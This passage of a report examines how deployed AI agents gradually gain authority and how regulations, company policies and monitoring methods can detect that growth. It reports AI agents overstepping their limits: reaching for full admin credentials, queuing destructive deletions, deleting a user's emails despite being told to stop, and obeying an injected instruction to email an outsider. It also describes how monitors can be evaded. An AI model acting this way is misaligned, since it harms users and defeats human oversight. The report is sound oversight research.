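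A bank's agent can therefore gain authority without triggering a review under that guidance. Supervisors can still object to unsafe practices, consumer protection law still applies, and the bank could choose to keep using the old approach. The exclusion may have been sensible if the regulators thought rules written for statistical models would fit agents badly, but it leaves each bank to decide which changes to an agent need a review.

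Akhtyamov proposes one way for a bank to review changes to an agent that adapts itself. The agent may change its instructions, the way it uses tools and the checks it performs, while the underlying model stays fixed. Software tests each change and records the result before the change takes effect, which amounts to a small review every time.

He tested the idea in simulations of software that flags a bank's risky clients. Analysts looked at every flagged client but only 5% of the rest, so they saw nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed risks. Without the full test, the system accepted any change that reduced the errors analysts could see. It adopted 309 harmful changes, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the clients it should have flagged. It had reduced false alarms partly by flagging fewer clients.

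With the test in place, the system adopted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none of those made it less accurate on past cases that Akhtyamov had held back. The simulations used simple rules instead of language models, and the right solution was always among the options, so they are better evidence that the test can sort good changes from bad ones than that real agents would adapt well.

The baseline also moves, because each change is compared with the current version. A change is allowed to spoil up to 0.5% of the cases that the current version gets right, as long as it significantly reduces the error it targets. In the worst case, ten such changes could together spoil almost 5% of the cases that the system got right before them. The simulations provided little evidence about this, because the system adopted fewer than two changes per run on average.

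A baseline that is too rigid can also block correct changes. When Akhtyamov judged changes against the answers that were correct before a new legal interpretation, the test rejected every change, including the correct ones. A person had to add the new interpretation to the test before it could accept them.

### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

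The department must review and update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. Scheduled reviews don't depend on anyone recognising that a change is important, so a department that had overlooked ten small changes would have to consider their combined result at the next review.

The directive also comes closer than most rules to measuring a system's authority. Its questionnaire covers whether the system assists a person or replaces one, and how reversible the effects of a decision are. If a department stopped checking an agent's decisions, an honest answer to the first question would change, and the score might rise. The department assesses the system against these questions rather than against an older version, which could be a lenient baseline.

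But officials fill in the questionnaire about their own system, and "scope" is vague enough that a modest rise in a spending limit may not count. The department also sets the review schedule. And the directive doesn't cover private companies, which run most of the agents that sell things, pay refunds and screen job applicants.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks

AI developers have their own triggers for reviewing models. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last model assessed this way. A model met this standard if its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training, had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of further training and similar improvements had accumulated.

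That trigger is well designed for gradual change, because the baseline stays at the last full assessment while small improvements add up. But it is based on capability, so a customer can give the same model access to its payroll without bringing the next assessment any closer.

Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A scheduled report can cover changes in how people use a model as well as changes in what the model can do. How much it shows about agents' authority depends on what Anthropic chooses to examine and how much of its customers' systems it can see.

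The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets its main thresholds by capability, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires evaluations of new frontier models and of agents that substantially advance what OpenAI's systems can do. It has another trigger for significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as major new features that make earlier reports out of date.

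This last trigger could cover some growth in authority. If OpenAI let an existing agent make purchases from any website, it might have to reconsider its earlier reports even if the model stayed the same. But OpenAI decides what is significant, and the framework deals with severe harms. A shop's loss of a few thousand euros in wrongful refunds is far below the scale of harm that either company's framework was written for.

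### The refunds agent under each regime

In the earlier example, the shop's refunds agent went from €50 to about €728 over twelve monthly releases, each adding 25%. The table assumes that the agent keeps the same model and purpose and works for an organisation to which each regime applies. The second row also assumes that the agent already has a high-risk purpose.

| Regime | Trigger | Baseline | Does authority count? | Releases that need a new review |
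|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, customer service agent | A change to a high-risk purpose | None | No | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk agent | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Initial conformity assessment | Indirectly, through oversight and risk management | Unclear; none if the provider planned for €728 |
| EU rules on modified models | Further training above one third of the original compute | Original model | No | None |
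| US banking guidance of 2026 | None for agents | None | No | None |
| Canada's directive | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled date | None; officials update their answers | Partly | The next scheduled review; arguably all twelve |
| Anthropic's policy, versions 2 and 3 | A notably more capable model; risk reports on a schedule | Last assessed model for capability | Rarely | None |
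| OpenAI's framework of 2025 | A more capable system, or significantly different deployment | Existing reports | Partly | None |

In every row with a trigger, the organisation responsible for the system is the first to judge whether the trigger has been met. An authority may disagree later, but only if it knows about the change. The shop's own fixed-baseline rule requires a review whenever the limit has doubled since the last review, so it would have triggered reviews at releases 4, 8 and 12.

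The customer service agent does get a full review if the shop then lets it decide who may pay in instalments. The shop would have to assess the agent with its €728 limit and all the other authority it has gained by then. The Act can therefore lead to a review of authority that has built up over the years, but only if the agent's purpose later changes. A shop that never made that change could keep raising the limit to €5,000 without a full review.

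### The case for tiers based on purpose

Lawmakers have good reasons not to base AI rules mainly on a product's authority. A company can usually tell before it builds a product whether it will screen job applicants, but the product's effective authority is harder to predict because it depends on customers' settings and how carefully their staff check its work. If the tier changed whenever those did, the same product might be high-risk at one customer and low-risk at another, and the vendor might have no way to know which duties would apply next month.

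An agent's purpose is also a fairly good guide to the harm it could do. An agent that can pay €728 in refunds has more financial authority than one that only ranks job applicants, but a wrong ranking can deprive someone of a career. In many such cases, a rule based on spending limits or the number of tools would treat the less harmful agent as the riskier one.

Defenders of the Act can also point to the monitoring and incident reporting that the European Commission describes for high-risk systems, which continue whether or not anything has changed. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If that template covered changes in permissions and in how often people approve actions, monitoring could reveal growth in an agent's authority even when no single update had triggered a review.

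This is a strong defence for high-risk agents but a much weaker one for the refunds agent, which isn't high-risk and so has no monitoring plan under the Act. Data protection and consumer law still apply to the refunds agent and give customers some recourse if it misuses their data or wrongly refuses a refund. But these laws don't require anyone to examine the agent's authority as a whole.

The Commission reviews the high-risk list every year and can add uses to it without new legislation. Under Article 7, when deciding whether to add a use, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override it. A system's authority therefore matters more when the Commission writes the list than when the list is applied. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and ordinary shop refunds don't obviously belong to any of them.

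## How deployed AI agents come to hold more authority

The triggers in AI laws and company policies are usually a new purpose or a more capable model. Deployed agents also gain authority through other changes, some as small as a click on "always allow". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* lists the parts of an agent that can change while its earlier authorisation stays in force, including its model, instructions, tools, settings, memory and subagents (other agents it uses for part of a task). Its credentials and the habits of the people who supervise it can change too.

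The table applies eight such channels to the shop's refunds agent. Products keep different records, so the last column describes a typical case.

| Channel | Example | Who usually decides | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | The agent can now settle disputes that it used to hand to staff | The vendor | Release notes |
| New tools | It can open the stock system | A user or administrator | A list of current connections |
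| Longer memory | It keeps notes on how staff settled past cases | Whoever switches memory on | The latest notes |
| Edited instructions | "Ask a manager if unsure" becomes "use your judgement" | Anyone who can edit the text | Earlier versions, if the shop keeps them |
| Looser approval | Staff click "always allow" for refunds | The person who sees the prompt | A line in a settings file |
| Passing on | It hands difficult cases to a second agent | The first agent, during a task | Often only the first agent's activity |
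| Wider credentials | It gets an administrator's key because the narrower one kept failing | Whoever sets up the key | The payment system's access list |
| Less checking | Staff approve refunds without reading them | Nobody in particular | Approvals that look the same as careful ones |

An agent can also take authority that nobody gave it, for example by breaking into a payment system. That is a different problem from authority creep, in which people give the agent its authority.

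### New models and longer unattended work

A more capable model can do more with the same permissions. One possible sign of this is that people leave agents to work alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

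New models probably don't explain most of that growth, because it was smooth, whereas better models would have caused a jump at each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, while the product also improved.

Turn length is only a rough measure of authority, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

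### Tools, memory and instructions

Connecting a tool increases an agent's authority more directly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. The count doesn't show how many of these tools were connected to an agent.

An agent's connection to another system usually lasts until someone removes it. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, warn that permissions granted without an end date accumulate and outlast the reasons for them. A shop that connects its agent to a supplier's database for one stocktake may leave the connection in place for years.

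Memory and instructions affect what an agent does with its existing access. Suppose the refunds agent stores a note that a manager once accepted a late return from a loyal customer. It may start to treat that exception as a rule, even though nobody has changed its permissions. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can also draw on a user's connected Google apps, so an account connected for one task may influence answers to later requests.

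Some research systems let an agent rewrite its own instructions and memory while it works. An agent that can edit its own settings might remove its approval step. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that guards against this. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, because doing so could change their permissions.

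### Looser approval settings

Evidence on memory and instructions is still mostly designs and examples, but the data on approval settings is better. At the time of Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

This may partly reflect differences between people. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day or more, and these heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic also notes that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

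Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is a reasonable way to supervise coding, because people can test code before they release it. It would offer less protection against a wrong payment or email, which can take effect before anyone interrupts.

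Other choices last beyond a single session. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program to run allows almost any command, because a Python program can issue commands itself.

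The same post reports that 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has set a different one. In auto mode, software checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. Auto mode ignores the broadest of the users' standing rules but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when a user switches to another mode.

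*Hedwig* (2026), a prototype coding agent, uses a developer's past approvals, rejections and corrections to learn how often to ask permission. This could spare a careful developer many unnecessary prompts. But if the developer had been approving requests without reading them, the agent could learn from those approvals to ask less often.

### Independent figures on coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies. It draws on almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

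In the Claude Code sessions, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and that rate stayed stable. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported.

Developers also left more of the coding to agents. In February 2026, an agent wrote over 99% of the code that developers kept in under 20% of sessions. Within eight months, that share rose to over 50%. Sessions of this kind introduced 0.47 security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code.

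The developers were still paying attention, since they objected to the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts. But these volunteers were early adopters who published their logs, so they may supervise agents differently from other users. They may also have objected to finished work without checking the actions that produced it.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97% of the requests were safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether users notice dangerous requests. To test that, researchers have to insert some dangerous requests.

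Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to approval prompts during coding tasks. The testers did not know which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt, and testers approved it 86% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is approval fatigue, which Zhang and Zhang call consent fatigue. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool.

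The testers had none of their own files to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Low stakes could explain why the testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, but not why they caught fewer late in a session, since the stakes hadn't changed. The decline could also have occurred because the testers who saw more than 50 prompts were the quickest to click.

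Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If that result holds in ordinary use, the new default reduced Claude Code's effective authority to do serious damage, even though fewer people now approve its actions. The new default also gave the agent more freedom to do routine work.

Approving an agent's actions without close review is also common among programmers who review its code carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as using the internet or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%.

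Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less closely. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures could be higher or lower.

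### Standing rules and misleading prompts

Deciding in advance what an agent may do might avoid the problem of tired reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

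One group decided on every action as it came up and allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Another group first wrote its own rules for four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data), and 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead.

The people who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions they hadn't requested, but still reported a high level of control. Yan assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Still, the results suggest that writing rules can make people feel in control even when they have decided little.

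A person may also approve a harmful action because the approval prompt leaves out information they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are allowed, but approving it would send data that the user wanted to keep private.

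In one experiment, 80 people made 960 decisions about an AI agent's requests for approval. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a prompt that restated the user's restriction and described the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24%. A plain log of the steps reduced the figure to 33%, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the extra benefit of organising it remains uncertain. The organised prompt also took longer to review, with a median of 33 seconds instead of 16 for the conventional one. An office worker who sees a hundred prompts a day would spend almost half an hour more reviewing them.

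### Subagents and broad credentials

Baumann and colleagues found that the agent passed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. This doesn't necessarily add authority, since a subagent with only part of the first agent's access can do no more than the first agent could. The agents' total authority grows if the subagent has its own credentials or if passing on a task avoids an approval step.

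When an agent passes work to another agent, the person who authorised the first one may never find out. Bucci and colleagues warn that an audit log may show only the first agent's authorised activity, and not the delegation. They don't recommend banning delegation completely, because people then tend to share credentials, which gives every agent full access.

Agents often hold wider credentials than a task needs because narrow ones take more effort to set up. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. If a tired employee had approved the use of that role instead, the agent's mistake would have become a permission granted by a person.

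In another session at the company, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Nobody had asked for these actions, and they were a threat only because the session had such wide access.

### How ChatGPT asks for access

Consumer agents present many of these choices to people with no technical training. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are personal agents that work with apps a user connects, according to the company's *ChatGPT* help pages. Users can also save a payment card in ChatGPT and approve purchases with it.

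To connect an app, a user signs in to the outside account and reviews the services and permissions requested, as OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* explains. A separate setting controls when ChatGPT asks before using that access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four options, though not every account or app offers all of them:

- "Always ask", which covers both reading and making changes;
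- "Allow read actions", which still requires approval for changes;
- "Allow low-risk actions", under which riskier ones may need approval or be refused;
- "Allow all actions", which removes the additional prompts.

Users can also widen an agent's access from the approval prompt. Besides approving a single action, they may be able to approve all future low-risk actions or choose "Always allow" for that account. Someone who only wants to send one email can therefore approve hundreds of later requests with the same click.

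OpenAI limits this in several ways. Its standard account-wide setting doesn't include "Allow all actions". "Always allow" isn't available to members of employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. Dots have their own guidance on when they need approval.

Switching back to "Always ask" restores the prompts, but ChatGPT keeps the access the user granted through the outside provider. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account.

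### Damage that depended on earlier permissions

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identified problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. Of those 105, 80 involved automatic approval. The paper explains that some users had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them per session. In those cases, turning off the prompts had removed a chance to stop the damage.

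In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, prompts didn't make clear what a command would do. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain almost anything. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

Yan recounts a case in which an agent's access mattered more than its instructions. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox without her permission and didn't stop when she told it to. The agent already had the access it needed to delete them, and her instruction to confirm didn't limit that access.

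Both sources show how an earlier permission can make later damage possible, but neither documents authority building up over months. The evidence that agents' authority grows is therefore stronger than the evidence that gradual growth has caused serious harm.

### Deliberate increases that helped

Many people give agents more authority because they get good results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Even so, fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision.

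Automatic checks may also be safer than human ones. Anthropic studied sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The increase in authority can also be small and deliberate. *PegasusAI Studio* removed approval prompts for edits inside a user's project folders but kept them for submitting computing jobs. Its operators had not moved any type of action to full autonomy. This arrangement spares people many trivial requests while leaving a clear record of what the agent may do alone.

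### Agents inside companies

Most of these measurements concern programmers, and there is much less evidence on agents that handle a company's customers, payments or records. OpenAI's workspace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, but the person who builds an agent can alter that requirement, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. An employee could therefore loosen an agent's approvals within the limits that administrators have set. However, calls to connected apps appear in the compliance logs that OpenAI provides to enterprise customers.

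The best available data across companies is Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude estimated these figures from limited context and tended to overestimate human involvement. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

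Anthropic also couldn't reliably link separate actions into sessions, so the sample can't show whether any one company's agent gained authority over time. Customers may have checks that Anthropic doesn't see, and may have given an agent credentials that look ordinary in a single action.

Outside researchers have even less data. Anthropic acknowledges that data on how people use AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. In spring 2026 it let three research groups study its usage data through a tool that shows only aggregated results. One group, at Stanford, found that in over half of Claude conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. This finding describes what people delegated at one point in time and doesn't show how their agents' permissions changed.

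Companies themselves may not have the necessary records. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without such records, a company might know what its agent can do today but not when the agent gained each permission or who approved it.

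## Detecting growth in an agent's authority

To detect authority creep, a reviewer has to know what an agent could do on at least two dates. Researchers have paid little attention to this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run for long periods, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It describes many ways to grant or check permissions but almost none to audit whether a permission was still valid when the agent used it.

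### A dated inventory

The simplest record is a dated list of an agent's permissions, spending limits, approval rules and credentials. It should also include who granted each one and why. Four releases after the shop's refunds agent started, part of its list might look like this.

| Item on 31 May | Setting | Granted | Reason | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | €122 | 1 May, by the shop manager | Fewer delays | 31 May |
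| Payment key | Refunds of any amount | 2 January, by the vendor | Initial setup | 31 May |
| Supplier database | Read access | 3 March, by the stock team | One stocktake | 5 March |

A reviewer would probably ask why the payment key has no limit and why the agent can still open a database it last used 12 weeks ago. The shop's written policy might mention neither, so whoever compiles the inventory should take it from the systems themselves. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests working out what an agent can reach from its active access tokens, policy settings, delegated credentials and open sessions.

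They also tested whether leftover permissions matter. In a simulated office task, a small language model had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After it sent the reply, it received a delivery receipt with a hidden instruction to email an outsider. The model attempted to send that email in all 12 runs. In the nine runs where it still had permission to send, the email went out. In the other three, the permission had expired after the reply was sent, so the second email failed and the model finished its task normally.

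This test covered one task and one model, and the researchers had specified in advance which permission each step needed. Organizations rarely know their agents' needs that precisely, but they can at least look for permissions that nobody has used for months.

### Why identifiers come first

An inventory is much more useful if a reviewer can connect it to what the agent did. *Medical Device Reporting (MDR) Rate in 510(k) Cleared Devices Using Multiple Predicates*, a study by the FDA's device centre, CDRH, shows what happens without that connection. It examined 18,332 submissions from 2005 to 2009. Devices that cited more than five predicates averaged 5.35 adverse event reports each, about three times the average for devices with one predicate.

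Staff looked more closely and found that three devices with many reports accounted for at least part of the difference. The FDA's computer systems couldn't reliably count predicates, and most reports lacked the information needed to identify the 510(k) product involved.

CDRH concluded that citing five or more predicates did not appear to be an independent risk factor. That conclusion is too strong, because the data are too poor to establish or rule out a link. The study is better evidence that a regulator should give products usable identifiers before it tries to compare their safety.

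The same applies to complaints about an agent. If every refund decision were labelled with the agent's exact version, the shop could calculate the rate of wrongful refusals for each version and see whether it rose after the agent received a new permission. Surapani and colleagues recommend that records also show whose authority the agent used, for which task, and through which other agents.

### A fingerprint of the configuration

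An ordinary version number is a weak identifier because someone can edit an agent's instructions without changing the number. A configuration fingerprint is more reliable. Software creates one by running a list of the agent's components through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if any listed component changes.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes putting a hash of an agent's tools and permissions in a digital certificate that also names the agent's model. Each time the agent requests access to a protected system, software recalculates the hash. If the new hash doesn't match the one in the certificate, the agent loses access until a person or organisation authorises the new configuration. The basic check takes about 97 microseconds, so speed is not an obstacle to running it on every request.

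However, a fingerprint covers only what is on the list. Zhou leaves out memory because it changes during ordinary use. If the refunds agent stores a note that late returns are acceptable, its fingerprint stays the same. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so a supplier could change what a tool does without changing the hash.

A vendor could also replace the model without saying so. To check for this, Zhou suggests rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers. If 100 randomly chosen reruns all match, a reviewer can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of requests would give a different result, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) is roughly 0.03. The method suits some models better than others, because Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference among nine models in how consistently they repeated their answers.

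Hashing everything would cause the opposite problem, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions could cut off the agent's access. A shop could instead keep separate hashes for the model, instructions, tools and memory. A reviewer would then see which part had changed, and the shop could decide which changes should void the agent's credentials.

### Authorization continuity

Zhang and Zhang offer a way to make that decision. Their idea, authorization continuity, means that a currently valid grant of authority covers every protected action an agent takes. Whoever grants authority specifies a fixed ceiling on what the agent may do and a "transition envelope", the kinds of change under which the grant can remain valid.

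These conditions are separate. Suppose the shop's grant allows the agent to add notes to its memory but not to switch to another company's model. If the vendor switches models, the grant is suspended even if the agent never pays more than €50, because the shop approved a particular agent and a different one is now using that agent's authority.

Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch:

- the model, instructions or memory that control the agent's choices;
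- its tools and credentials;
- the agents to which it passes work;
- the stage of the task, such as moving from drafting an email to sending it;
- the outside content that has a lasting influence on it;
- the safeguards around it, such as approval rules and logs.

A fingerprint of the agent's tools mainly covers the second of these and would miss a change in the stage of the task.

The paper reports no experiments. Its main result is a proof that changes to an agent can't take it beyond its authority ceiling if certain conditions hold. In particular, a monitor outside the agent's control must check every protected action, and it must never underestimate what the agent can do.

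They give an example of why the last condition matters. An agent gains a network tool, but the monitor receives no notice of it. The agent then runs a permitted software test that sends its output over the network. The monitor detects only a test and approves it every time. Anyone who buys a monitoring product should therefore find out whether it receives notice of changes to the agent.

Several permitted changes may together open a route that none of them opens alone, and Zhang and Zhang leave this problem largely unsolved. They also don't know how often grants outlast the conditions they were made under. They propose a first study to measure how often a grant persists after a change, how often the agent then exceeds its original authority, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to approve again.

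### Comparing versions

A reviewer should compare each version with the last reviewed version, to see the total growth in the agent's authority, and also with the previous version, to find who made a change and undo it.

Comparing long inventories in full is tedious. In device regulation, product codes offer a shortcut. Lefkovich and Rothenberg used them to find possible jumps in the da Vinci Si's ancestry. They relied on public records because requesting unpublished ones would have taken an estimated 18 to 24 months.

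For agents, the equivalent of a product code could be a short list of action types, such as reading personal data, sending messages to outsiders, moving money and deleting records. A person would review any agent that gained a new type of action. This would take little effort and would show when a refunds agent that could only read customer records became able to email them.

Tracking an agent's authority by type would miss growth within a type. Of the 50 devices in the da Vinci Si's ancestry, 17 had the same code, for computer-controlled surgical instruments, so the codes can't show how those 17 differed. Similarly, a refund limit that rises from €50 to €728 stays under "moving money". Broader categories miss even more differences. For example, the FDA's general descriptions put about half of the 50 devices under "endoscope and accessories".

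### Why one score can mislead

Some changes to an agent add one power and remove another, which makes it hard to give each version a single authority score and review the agent whenever the score rises. Suppose version A of the refunds agent can pay up to €200 but can't send email, while version B can pay only €50 but can email anyone. Neither can do everything the other can, so neither clearly has more authority.

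Any single score hides this, because the ranking of A and B depends on the weight chosen for email. If the shop gives one point for every €50 of the limit and w points for email, A scores 4 and B scores 1 + w, so B scores higher only if w is more than 3.

A lower score can also be mistaken for a reduction in the permissions an agent keeps after their last use. Yu and colleagues count unnecessary permissions at each step of a task. Suppose a shop's agent reads an order, pays a refund and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. If the agent has all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at every step, or six in total. If it receives each permission only when needed but never loses any, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The score has halved, but permissions kept after their last use account for three points in both cases. To remove those points, the shop would have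 to make permissions expire.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their permissions during a task. The study gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a tempting but unauthorised shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded limits on data, tools and time more often than Qwen3.6-27B, but it strayed from the requested task less often.

The model that looked safest, Llama 4 Maverick, exceeded its permissions in only 3% of runs. But it also completed only 27% of its tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. Cao and colleagues therefore report task success alongside the breaches. Because they designed the tasks to elicit breaches, their results don't show how often breaches occur in ordinary use.

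The shop is better off tracking each part of the agent's authority separately, so that a lower refund limit can't cancel out new access to email. A few combined figures are still useful if they have a natural unit, such as the euros the agent could pay out in a day without approval.

### Signals from use

To tell whether staff have stopped reading what they approve, a reviewer needs figures on how people use the agent, because inventories and fingerprints can't show this.

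| Signal | Possible sign of growth | Harmless explanation | How someone could disguise growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions without approval | Rises | More requests are routine | Have a script click "approve" |
| Rejection rate | Falls | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Reject a few harmless requests |
| Largest irreversible action | Grows | One customer returned an expensive item | Split a €500 payment into ten of €50 |
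| Number of systems changed | Grows | The IT department split one system in two | Send every change through one connecting service |

The rejection rate is the hardest to interpret, so the shop could occasionally insert a request that staff should reject, as Anthropic did with its paid testers.

The other signals are more useful in pairs. Ten €50 refunds to one customer in a day would keep the largest payment small but stand out in that customer's daily total.

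### A cumulative-sum test

Detecting growth in the refund limit takes no statistics, since anyone can compare €122 with €50. Usage figures vary by chance, which makes slow growth harder to see. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small excesses over a fixed baseline and signals growth when the total passes a set threshold.

Suppose the refunds agent handles 150 refunds a week and pays 60% of them without approval when the shop reviews it. Chance alone would make that share vary with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, because √(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04. The shop ignores the first 2 points above the baseline and adds up the rest. The running total S after week t is:

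S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + share − 60 − 2)

The shop investigates if the total exceeds 16 points (four standard deviations). In this invented example, the underlying share rises by about one point a week.

| Week | Share without approval | Share minus 62 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 65% | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 61% | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 70% | +8 | 10 |
| 5 | 61% | −1 | 9 |
| 6 | 67% | +5 | 14 |
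| 7 | 63% | +1 | 15 |
| 8 | 71% | +9 | 24 (alarm) |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in week 8. By then, a rule that flags only a single week above 72%, three standard deviations over the baseline, would not have raised one. Comparing each week with the one before would show the figure going up and down.

Hospitals use such tests to monitor surgeons. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* that in a simpler chart whose total can go below zero, a run of good results can mask a later run of bad ones. They also adjust for each patient's risk. The shop could similarly expect a higher share without approval in a week with many simple returns.

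After an alarm, the total resets to zero so that monitoring can continue. The baseline should stay at 60% unless a reviewer has approved a higher one.

### What false alarms cost

A lower threshold detects growth sooner but causes more false alarms. The table uses average run lengths from SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual. The last column assumes that a company has 100 agents like this one and tracks ten signals for each.

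| Threshold | Time between false alarms for one signal | Time to detect a lasting 4-point rise | False alarms a week for 1,000 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 8.5 |
| 16 points | 335 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 3.0 |
| 20 points | 931 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 1.1 |

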